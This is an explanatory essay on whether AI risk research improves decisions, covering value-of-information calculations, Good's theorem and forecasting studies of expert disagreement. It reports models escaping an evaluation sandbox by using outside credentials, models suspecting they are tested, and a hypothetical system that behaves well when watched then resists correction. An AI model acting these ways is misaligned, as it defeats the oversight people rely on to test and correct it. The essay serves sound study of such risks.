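# Does understanding AI risks better lead to better decisions about them?

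## What is AI risk research, and whose decisions is it meant to improve?

AI risk research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, how likely that harm is, and what might reduce it. Much of the field concerns catastrophic AI risk, which is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. Researchers who study these risks in advance expect someone to use the results. For example, a company might hold back a dangerous system, or a government might stock the right vaccine before it needs one. But even good research won't improve decisions if officials ignore it.

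### What counts as a catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the causes of AI catastrophe into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" systems that escape control. It reserves "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. Races are probably best understood as making the other three causes more likely, because a company in a hurry skips precautions. That leaves misuse, accident and loss of control as the ways a catastrophe could begin.

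An example of misuse would be a terrorist group using an AI system to grow a pathogen its members could not have made alone. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a system for designing medicines, changed its scoring to reward toxicity, and generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. A list of molecules is still far from being a weapon, because someone has to make and deliver the substance. Risk researchers spend much of their effort studying how much AI helps with those steps.

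In an accident, nobody intends the harm. An employee might publish a powerful model by mistake before anyone had added safeguards, and no one could recall the copies. In a loss of control, a system trained towards a slightly wrong goal would behave well while people were watching, then resist correction once it could.

Some measures against these dangers are preventive and make a catastrophe less likely to begin, as when companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. Others limit damage by making a catastrophe smaller, or easier to recover from, once it has begun. Examples include vaccine stockpiles and hospitals that can keep working when their computer networks fail. How much each kind can achieve depends on the danger. Damage limitation cannot help after extinction, and against an engineered virus it would have to be in place beforehand, because a virus can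 spread very quickly. The omicron variant of the coronavirus had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

### How capable the systems are in late 2026

The AI systems of late 2026 are very strong where a computer can check the answer and weaker where a person has to judge it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, reports fast gains in the skills that AI research requires and growing difficulty in measuring them. On METR's original set of tasks, the length of task that leading models could manage, measured by how long a person needs to finish it, doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR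 asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Developers make larger claims. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #196*, credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from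 data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the gap between benchmark scores and real work is widening. How far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work is disputed, and the answer affects how dangerous these systems are, because making a weapon or running a research programme includes many steps that no program can grade.

### Three kinds of research

Risk research is the study of how likely and how severe a danger is, and how it would come about. A recent example is METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. The concern is that AI that builds better AI could leave people little time to make each generation safe. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a restricted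 version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly. It did not assess whether the model had safe aims or whether Anthropic had kept to its own policies. Evaluations of this kind usually cover a small part of the danger, and a reassuring result on one question is weak evidence about the rest.

Safeguard research develops or tests measures meant to reduce a risk. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a project on automated monitors, which are programs that watch an AI system's behaviour for signs of trouble. METR wants to measure how well these monitors work and to find patterns that would help people predict their performance.

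The same experiment can be both risk research and safeguard research. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, and made most of the tasks impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The 3.1% is risk research for someone who wants to know how often the model breaks out, and the comparison with 39% is safeguard research for an engineer who has changed the training and wants to know whether the change worked.

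Strategy research asks which risks and which measures deserve effort first. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson define it as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". Their essay is an example, since they ask which kind of research people who want to reduce existential risk should do next. They answer that strategy research should come first while the field is young. They separate it from tactics research, which takes a plan as given and asks how to carry out part of it, such as how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI. They also argue that people need a view of which dangers matter most before they can tell how a new fact, such as an improved method of writing genes, should change what they do.

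### Who decides

AI developers make the earliest choices. They decide whether to train a system, which abilities to give it, whether to release it and to whom, and whether to pause. Anthropic made several of these choices for its November 2026 release, which offered one underlying model in two versions. The public got Fable 5.2, with filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, while organisations must apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also held back gains during training in some skills that could speed up AI development. Anthropic had explained its reason for such filters in June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warning that people could use the unguarded model to do serious damage, especially in cybersecurity.

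Governments can test systems themselves, require a licence before release, prepare for emergencies, and negotiate limits with one another. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Officials have less information than developers do, because most of the relevant research happens inside the companies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a yearly review with more than 100 contributing experts, is one attempt to narrow that gap. The countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named someone to its advisory panel.

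Funders, mostly foundations and individual donors, decide what to pay for. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. A donor who could support METR could instead pay for better filters, vaccine research, or a campaign to slow AI development.

### How a finding could lower the risk

Research reduces a risk only if it yields a finding, the finding changes what a decision-maker believes, the new belief changes a decision, and the decision reduces the risk.

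An invented case shows how each link can break. A company plans to release a model in a month, and its chief executive wants to know whether the model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. She hires a laboratory to run a trial with a harmless stand-in virus. Half the volunteers may use the model, and the other half may use only the internet. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift, meaning how much more people achieve at a dangerous task with an AI system than without it.

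The trial may yield no usable finding. If only two volunteers in each group finish before the money runs out, the laboratory cannot distinguish a helpful model from a useless one. The trial may instead show a large uplift, but the chief executive decides that the volunteers were cleverer than any likely attacker and does not change her mind. She may accept the result but still release the model on schedule because a rival is about to launch a similar one and her investors are impatient. Finally, she may restrict the model but fail to stop the attacker, who uses an equally capable one that is free to download elsewhere.

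If each link had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold one time in sixteen (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The trial can still be worth running if it costs little and the possible loss is enormous, because the value of information (how much better a decision can be expected to turn out if a finding arrives first) depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Research can also be useful without lowering the risk. A reliable finding of no uplift would spare the company a pointless restriction, although a false one could pass through the same chain just as easily and leave everyone worse off.

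In real cases, it is harder to tell whether a finding changed a decision. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. Because the safeguards did not change, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic kept them because of the tests or would have kept them anyway. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi has a related complaint about the next version's biological tests. He agrees that the results fell short of the next danger threshold, but wants to know what result would have crossed it.

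In May 2026 METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated AI research, partly because those claims drew on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

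### Why study the danger in advance

People have made most technologies safe by learning from failures. After the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, investigators could establish what had gone wrong and engineers could change the design. This method requires survivors who can still change things. After human extinction, nobody would be left to investigate, and after a lasting loss of control, people could not act on what they learned. People can use knowledge about such dangers only if they acquire it beforehand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August similarly has separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats.

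The other half of the case is that safeguards take time to build. Work on a safeguard must start early enough to finish before the danger arrives, and any research needed to choose the right safeguard must finish before that work starts. Rapid progress makes this harder. If the four-month doubling on METR's original tasks continued, AI systems would be able to handle tasks 64 times as long by the time a two-year safeguard project was finished, because two years contain six doublings. Hendrycks and colleagues warn for this reason that waiting for more advanced systems before acting may mean acting too late. They would rather not depend again on the kind of luck seen in the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

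This is a strong argument for having the knowledge early, but it does not establish that research can supply the knowledge or that anyone will use it. Most doubts about the field concern those two points. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so estimates of how likely one is may reflect little more than the estimator's prior opinions. Tests may misrepresent how a system behaves in ordinary use, a worry that grew when Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Competing companies and governments may accept bad news and carry on regardless. Waiting for findings can become an excuse to delay a sensible precaution that is already available. Findings can also help the wrong people. Anthropic's stated reason for removing most of the key evidence from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D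 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that it did not want to speed up other developers. The same money and talent might also reduce the risk further if they went to political campaigning or emergency preparation.

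## When does information improve a decision, and how is its value calculated?

Information improves a decision when it could lead someone to choose differently and the new choice would turn out better on average. To put a number on the value of information, Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, measures the drop in the lowest expected loss that the decision-maker can achieve. An expected loss is the average of the possible losses, with each one weighted by its probability. As a formula:

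value of information = lowest expected loss without the finding − expected loss when the finding comes before the choice

To calculate the value of information, someone has to list the options and the possible states of the world, give each state a probability, and assign a loss to each combination of option and state.

### Whether to release a system

The chief executive in the earlier example must decide whether to release a new model. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is hazardous. Releasing a hazardous model would cause a loss of 100, in a unit that combines lives, money and whatever else she cares about, and releasing a safe one would cause no loss. Holding the model back would cause a loss of 15 in revenue and benefits to users, whether or not it is hazardous.

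Without research, she should release it. The expected loss from release is 10 (0.10 × 100), which is less than the 15 she would lose by holding back. She would change her mind if she thought the danger more likely. The decision threshold is the probability of danger at which the better choice switches from one option to another. Here it is 15%, because at that probability the expected loss from release is also 15. For any choice of this shape:

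decision threshold = cost of holding back ÷ loss from releasing a hazardous system

Now suppose she could learn for certain whether the system is hazardous. She would hold it back in the one case in ten where it is, losing 15, and release it at no loss in the other nine. Her expected loss would fall by 8.5, to 1.5 (0.10 × 15). This reduction is the expected value of perfect information, the value of research that removes all uncertainty about the question. No study of the hazard can be worth more to her than that, so she can turn down any that costs 9, however good the laboratory is.

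The most that information can be worth to her depends on how probable she thinks the danger is beforehand. Perfect information would be worth only 0.85 if she started at 1% and 1.5 if she started at 90%, because it would almost always confirm the decision she would have made anyway, which is to release in the first case and hold back in the second. It would be worth the most, 12.75, if her estimate were exactly at the 15% threshold, where releasing and holding back look equally good to her.

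When only one precaution is available, higher stakes raise the value of research only up to a point. If releasing a hazardous system would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold drops to 1.5%. At a 10% probability of danger, she would now hold back without any research, and perfect information would be worth 13.5. It would still be worth 13.5 if the loss were a million, because research could only spare her an unnecessary delay. A very large possible loss is therefore a strong reason to take the precaution, but a much weaker reason to study the danger further. Research can be worth more when she has several precautions to choose from. If there were two possible dangers, each precaution worked against only one of them, and she could take only one precaution, then knowing which danger she faced could be worth far more than either precaution costs.

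### Tests that make mistakes

Real tests miss some hazardous systems and raise false alarms about safe ones. Among 1,000 systems like hers, 100 would be hazardous and 900 safe. A test that catches 80% of hazardous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would flag 80 hazardous systems and 90 safe ones. A flag therefore raises the probability of danger from 10% to 47% (80 ÷ 170). That is well above the threshold, so she holds back the flagged systems and loses 2,550 (170 × 15). The other 830 include 20 hazardous systems that the test missed, so their probability of danger is 2.4%. That is far below the threshold, so she releases them all and loses 2,000 (20 × 100). Her total loss is 4,550, or 4.55 per system, compared with 10 per system without the test. The test is therefore worth 5.45 per system, nearly two-thirds as much as perfect information.

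A weaker test might catch 30% of hazardous systems and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. It would flag 30 hazardous systems and 180 safe ones, so a flag would raise the probability of danger to 14.3%. She would learn that the danger is over 40% likelier than she thought, but 14.3% is still below her 15% threshold. The test is worth 0 to her because she releases the system whether or not it is flagged. A company that starts with the same estimate but would lose only 12 from a delay, instead of 15, would have a threshold of 12%. It should delay if the test flags the system, so the same test would be worth about 0.5 to it.

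A test can also do harm. Suppose the chief executive trusts a test as if it were the good one above, but it flags 10% of hazardous systems and 10% of safe ones. A flagged system is then no more likely to be hazardous than an unflagged one. She holds back 10 hazardous systems and 90 safe ones at a loss of 1,500, and releases the other 90 hazardous ones at a loss of 9,000. Her expected loss is 10.5, compared with 10 without a test. If she knew how bad the test was, she would ignore it and avoid the extra loss, so the harm comes entirely from her trust in it.

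| Test | Hazardous systems flagged | Safe systems flagged | Probability of danger after a flag | What she does after a flag | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 10 | – |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | Holds back | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 47% | Holds back | 4.55 | 5.45 |
| Weak | 30% | 20% | 14.3% | Releases | 10 | 0 |
| Useless but trusted | 10% | 10% | 10% | Holds back | 10.5 | −0.5 |

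She can calculate these values more quickly. Each hazardous system she catches saves her 85 (100 − 15), and each false alarm loses her 15. The good test catches hazardous systems in 8% of all cases and raises false alarms in 9%, so it is worth 85 × 0.08 − 15 × 0.09 = 5.45. The same calculation gives −0.15 for the weak test, so she does better to ignore it. With her numbers, acting on a flag is worthwhile only if the test flags hazardous systems at least 1.6 times as often as safe ones.

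Xu describes a similar failure, in which a driver who wants to change lanes sees a truck braking in the next lane. In Xu's model, a braking truck often means that another car, hidden behind it, is cutting in. A driver who sees the truck slow down but doesn't ask why will take the gap and risk a crash, while one who had never looked would have stayed in lane. With Xu's numbers, looking without inferring why the truck is braking raises the expected loss from 0 to 0.02. Xu proves that looking and inferring together never have negative value, provided that the driver knows how often the two events occur together. The chief executive with the useless test lacks this kind of knowledge.

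### A calculation for asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Researchers can apply the same method to real catastrophes, although the numbers are much less reliable. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) applied it to global catastrophic risks, meaning threats to civilisation as a whole. He estimated how much a funder should be willing to pay for research before choosing between two protective measures. He assumed that tracking asteroids and deflecting dangerous ones would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years, and that stockpiling a year of very cheap food for seven billion people would cost $1,800 billion.

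Tracking helps only with bright objects that astronomers can spot years ahead, not with dark comets. Food would help after an impact by either, and after a nuclear war, because all of these could ruin harvests around the world. Barrett did not know how well either measure would work, so he assumed each could cut the relevant risks by anywhere from 10% to 90%. He put the yearly probability of a catastrophic nuclear war between zero and one in 1,000, most likely one in 10,000.

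A computer then drew 10,000 sets of values from these ranges and calculated which measure reduced risk more per dollar in each set. When Barrett left out nuclear war, tracking had a 99.9% chance of being the better buy. When he included it, the food stockpile had an 80% chance of being better, and the value of perfect information rose from $400 million to $2 billion.

Barrett measured risk reduction per dollar because he did not want to put a price on civilisation. Published estimates of what it is worth to prevent a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. He asked instead how much a funder could add to the bill for research before the informed choice bought no more safety per dollar than the uninformed one. His formula is:

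value of perfect information = average of [cost before × (risk reduction after ÷ risk reduction before) − cost after]

"Before" refers to the measure the funder would pick without the research, and "after" to the one they would pick with it. If the two are the same in every draw, every term in the average is zero.

The change in the preferred measure is more instructive than the dollar figures. Someone who studied only asteroids and comets would have backed the tracking programme with near certainty and seen little reason to ask about nuclear war. Barrett presents the numbers as an illustration. Another reason not to rely on them is that his derivation treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, and these usually differ.

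The model also leaves out much of what makes such decisions hard. It has a single funder with unlimited money who cares only about buying safety efficiently. Barrett points out that the real decisions are spread among government agencies such as NASA, charities, companies and individual researchers, each with other aims. The model assumes that risks stay constant over time, so it can't be used to decide when to do the research or which measure to start with. It also treats the catastrophes as independent, though one could weaken the world's defences against another. Barrett leaves out the cost of the research because he is calculating the most it could be worth. He thinks analysts could add most of these features, and suggests starting with a rough model of every major risk, then using value-of-information calculations to decide which parts to refine.

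Seth Baum, who directs the institute where Barrett did this work, gave a simpler example in its newsletter. If research shows that a $20 million project would reduce a risk as much as a $25 million one, he wrote, the research is worth $5 million, even if it costs far less. That is correct once the cheaper project has been identified. A funder deciding whether to pay for the research has to multiply the $5 million by the chance of identifying such a project, so a one-in-ten chance would make the research worth $500,000.

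### Good's theorem

None of the tests in the release example had a negative value as long as the chief executive knew how accurate the test was. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a racehorse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse will win is one number if you know only that the champion jockey is riding him, and another if you also know about the track and the other horses. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both numbers are correct relative to their own evidence. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to bet using the number based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that several people had reached Good's answer before him. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician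 Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

Good's answer concerns an ideal agent who always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is and losses are negative. She also updates her beliefs by a rule called conditionalisation. If a test raises a flag, she adopts the probability of danger that she had assigned to that case before the test. The theorem states that a free observation never lowers her expected utility, and raises it whenever she sees some chance of a result that would make her original choice no longer the best one.

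The good test from the release example shows why. Here are the expected losses for each option after each result, along with their average weighted by the probability of each result.

| | Flag (17% of cases) | No flag (83% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 47.1 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Hold back | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Better option for each result | 15 | 2.4 | 4.55 |

Without the test, she has to choose one row and accept its average, so the best she can do is 10. With the test, she can pick the lower number in each column, and an average of the lowest numbers can't be higher than the average of any single row. In symbols, if f(j, k) is the loss from option j after result k, multiplied by the probability of that result, then

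sum over k of [min over j of f(j, k)] ≤ min over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)]

The mathematics matches common sense. Someone who sees the result can still ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, so seeing it cannot leave her with worse options.

The theorem is about averages, so true evidence can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines a person who thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy outside. Staying in has a utility of 8 for her. Going out has a utility of 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy, an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it isn't raining. Going out now has an average utility of 10, so she goes, finds that it is windy, and gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had by staying in. It was still sensible to find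 out whether it was raining, because doing so raised her expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

The theorem also uses the agent's own probabilities, so it does not protect the chief executive from the useless test. On her probabilities the test is worth 5.45, and by Good's argument she should use it, though anyone who knew the true error rates would advise her not to. She is better protected if she can doubt the test. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to people who update on evidence they are not certain of. But her doubt has to be roughly the right size, and she can only find out whether it is by checking the test itself.

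True evidence can also lead to worse decisions when people don't consider how it was selected. Pettigrew imagines having a handkerchief in his pocket that is rose, teal or ochre, with equal probability. He will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. With a one in three chance of teal, you would refuse. But after either answer teal seems to have an even chance, so you would always accept, and asking would leave you worse off on average even though every answer is true. Your mistake is to ignore how he chooses his answer. If you knew his rule, you would infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief was ochre, and refuse the bet. A company that reads a laboratory's report without knowing which results the laboratory chose to publish is in much the same position.

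### Costs

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as it stands and looks for the error in the proof's assumptions. Most obviously, the proof assumes that evidence is free, which it rarely is. Pettigrew subtracts the cost. The good test is worth buying at any price below 5.45, after counting the staff who run it and any harm from the delay, though a pause can also give time to learn more. He would also have the decision-maker compare the test with other uses of the money.

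Information can have drawbacks even when it costs no money. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives the example of a friend who offers to reveal the murderer to someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express*. The information would spoil the book, and it isn't free in Good's sense because it changes the value of the outcomes. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) notes that Good's proof also assumes that the agent's choice does not affect the facts she is uncertain about. It adds that information can make people worse off when others react to it, which is a problem for rivals more than for a single agent.

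Costs are a minor problem for the theorem, since anyone who can estimate them can include them in the calculation. The remaining exceptions are more fundamental, because they are reasons to doubt that a sensible person has to be the kind of agent Good described.

### Imprecise probabilities

The chief executive may not be able to settle on 10%. Perhaps she can honestly say only that the probability of danger is between 1% and 30%, a range that includes her threshold. Many philosophers think such a person is perfectly rational, and they represent her opinion with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele show that she may pay to avoid free evidence.

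In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The overall chance of black is one half, so the bet has an expected gain of 1 and is worth taking.

Suppose the bettor can first find out which urn the coin selected. That urn could contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles. Her probability of drawing black, which was exactly one half, now ranges from 0 to 1, so her expected gain could be anything from −1 to 3. If she cautiously judges each option by the worst expected result in its range, she will refuse the bet whichever urn it is, and gain nothing. If she foresees this, she will pay almost 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

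Bradley and Steele compare her to a committee. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in one urn, and another is sure they are all in the other. Either member, betting alone, would want to know which urn the coin selected. But neither controls the later vote. If the committee settles disagreements by refusing to bet, both members would rather place the bet now, before they learn which urn was selected and disagree about whether to bet.

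They reply by giving up the cautious rule. They would reject an option only if it ranks below the same alternative under every probability in the set. They prove that this rule always permits learning free evidence. It sometimes also permits paying to avoid the evidence, but never requires doing so. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise opinions does better.

This keeps it rational to look at free evidence, but it gives little guidance to someone who has to pay for evidence. If the chief executive calculates the value of perfect information separately for each probability between 1% and 30%, she gets answers from 0.85 to 12.75. A study that costs 5 is worth buying at some of those values but not at others, and the permissive rule gives her no way to choose between them.

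### Aversion to risk

A person can also have precise probabilities but give bad outcomes more weight than expected utility theory allows. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of rational choice for such people. Her paper *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* describes situations in which the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the possible gains from evidence that isn't misleading.

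Pettigrew traces the difficulty to a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. You hold one of 100 lottery tickets. In the first choice, you can have £1 million for certain or take a gamble that pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90, and £5 million on tickets 91 to 100. Many people take the certain million. In the second choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing under either option. You can have £1 million on tickets 90 to 100, or nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on tickets 91 to 100. Many people prefer the chance of £5 million. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options.

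Suppose someone offers to tell you, before you choose, whether your number is above 89. If it is, both choices become the same one, between a certain £1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million. If you would then gamble, you would rather not know when facing the first choice, because knowing could lead you to give up the certain million you now prefer. If you would then take the £1 million, you would rather not know when facing the second choice, because knowing could lead you to give up the gamble you now prefer.

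Bradley and Steele find it hard to see how money spent on avoiding free evidence could be well spent, since a sensible person could just ignore evidence that did not help. On this view, a rule that makes people pay to stay ignorant is a bad one. Defenders of Allais's preferences can answer that a great many people find the choices reasonable, and that a theory of rationality that counts them as irrational may be too strict. Pettigrew notes that we hesitate to call such preferences irrational.

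In both the urn and the lottery, the harm comes from a later choice that the person can foresee and does not now want. Bradley and Steele recall Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew what he would do when he heard the Sirens. The bettor and the ticket-holder could also learn the evidence safely if they could bind themselves beforehand. A company could similarly decide before a test what it will do after each result. This prevents the evidence from doing harm, but leaves the company unable to respond to anything it failed to plan for.

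### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Unlike real people, Good's agent starts with a complete list of options and of the ways the world might be. If the chief executive worries about weapons but has never considered that the system might copy itself onto other computers, her table has no row for that danger and no probability for a test to raise. Her calculation may therefore leave out what goes wrong, even if she makes no errors in it.

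Research can also improve a decision by adding an option. Suppose researchers find a filter that costs 1 and makes even a hazardous system safe to release. She would install it and lose 1 instead of 10, a gain of 9, which is more than the 8.5 she would gain from knowing for certain whether the system was hazardous. The expected value of perfect information is therefore an upper limit only for research that answers the question she already had. Research that adds an option or reveals a danger she had overlooked can be worth more.

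One reply is to add an entry to the list for everything nobody has thought of yet. London and Mohseni describe a catch-all of this kind for options, which the agent can later break down into particular ones. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson offer another reply, that a rational person's present confidence should match the confidence she expects to have, on average, once she becomes aware of more possibilities. For example, she should be more worried now if she expects that thinking harder will make her more worried.

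London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for reflection on what one's options involve and how much one values them. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind. They show that, under broad conditions, an agent gains in expected utility by drawing such distinctions before she acts. One condition is that she does not already expect reflection to raise or lower her opinion of an option overall. Another is that she sees some chance of finding versions of the option that differ in value.

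The proof also requires a probability for each way the reflection might turn out. Assigning these probabilities seems reasonable for two people discussing an orange. It is much harder for a new kind of AI system, because the chief executive would have to say how likely she is to discover a danger she cannot yet describe. She might estimate this from how often tests of earlier systems found something nobody had been looking for, but that record is short and the next system may not resemble the last.

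## Does evidence change what informed people believe about AI risk?

Informed people have been much slower to change their minds about AI risk than the agent in Good's theorem, who revises her beliefs whenever she learns something relevant. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that collects and studies predictions, asked specialists and superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records) to estimate the risks from several threats to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had four months to discuss the questions and incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views.

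Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that they could not absorb them while also debating a dozen other questions.

### Two months of argument

The institute tested this explanation with a more intensive exercise in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the exercise, which brought together 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum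 and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

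| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates and nobody in it raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. The debate clearly contributed little to these changes, but nobody can say exactly how much because the study had no comparison group that followed the news without taking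 part in the debate.

Misunderstanding does not explain the result well either. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments roughly as the other side would have put them, although a few participants still felt misunderstood. The narrow definition of catastrophe explains some of the gap. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the focus on extinction could mislead, because he thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely. But the groups remained far apart when the organisers asked about a less extreme event, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median concerned participant gave that a 32% chance, and the median sceptic 1%.

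Scientists in other fields who work with their opponents report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scientists had new data to consider from studies they had run together, while the participants in the AI exercise mostly had each other's arguments.

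### The search for a decisive question

The organisers also asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Most of these questions had to have an answer by 2030. Of about 250 ideas, the participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour on each of four.

The crux expected to reduce the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one sceptic and one concerned participant, chosen because this pair had the median result for the question. The sceptic began at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would widen, because the concerned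 participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic only to 0.22%. If they did not, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Averaging the two cases, with a 22% chance of a positive finding, the researchers expect a gap of 21.48 points. (A plain weighted average gives 21.7. The published figure appears to apply a percentage from a logarithmic scale to the original gap.) About 95% of the disagreement would therefore remain after the question was answered.

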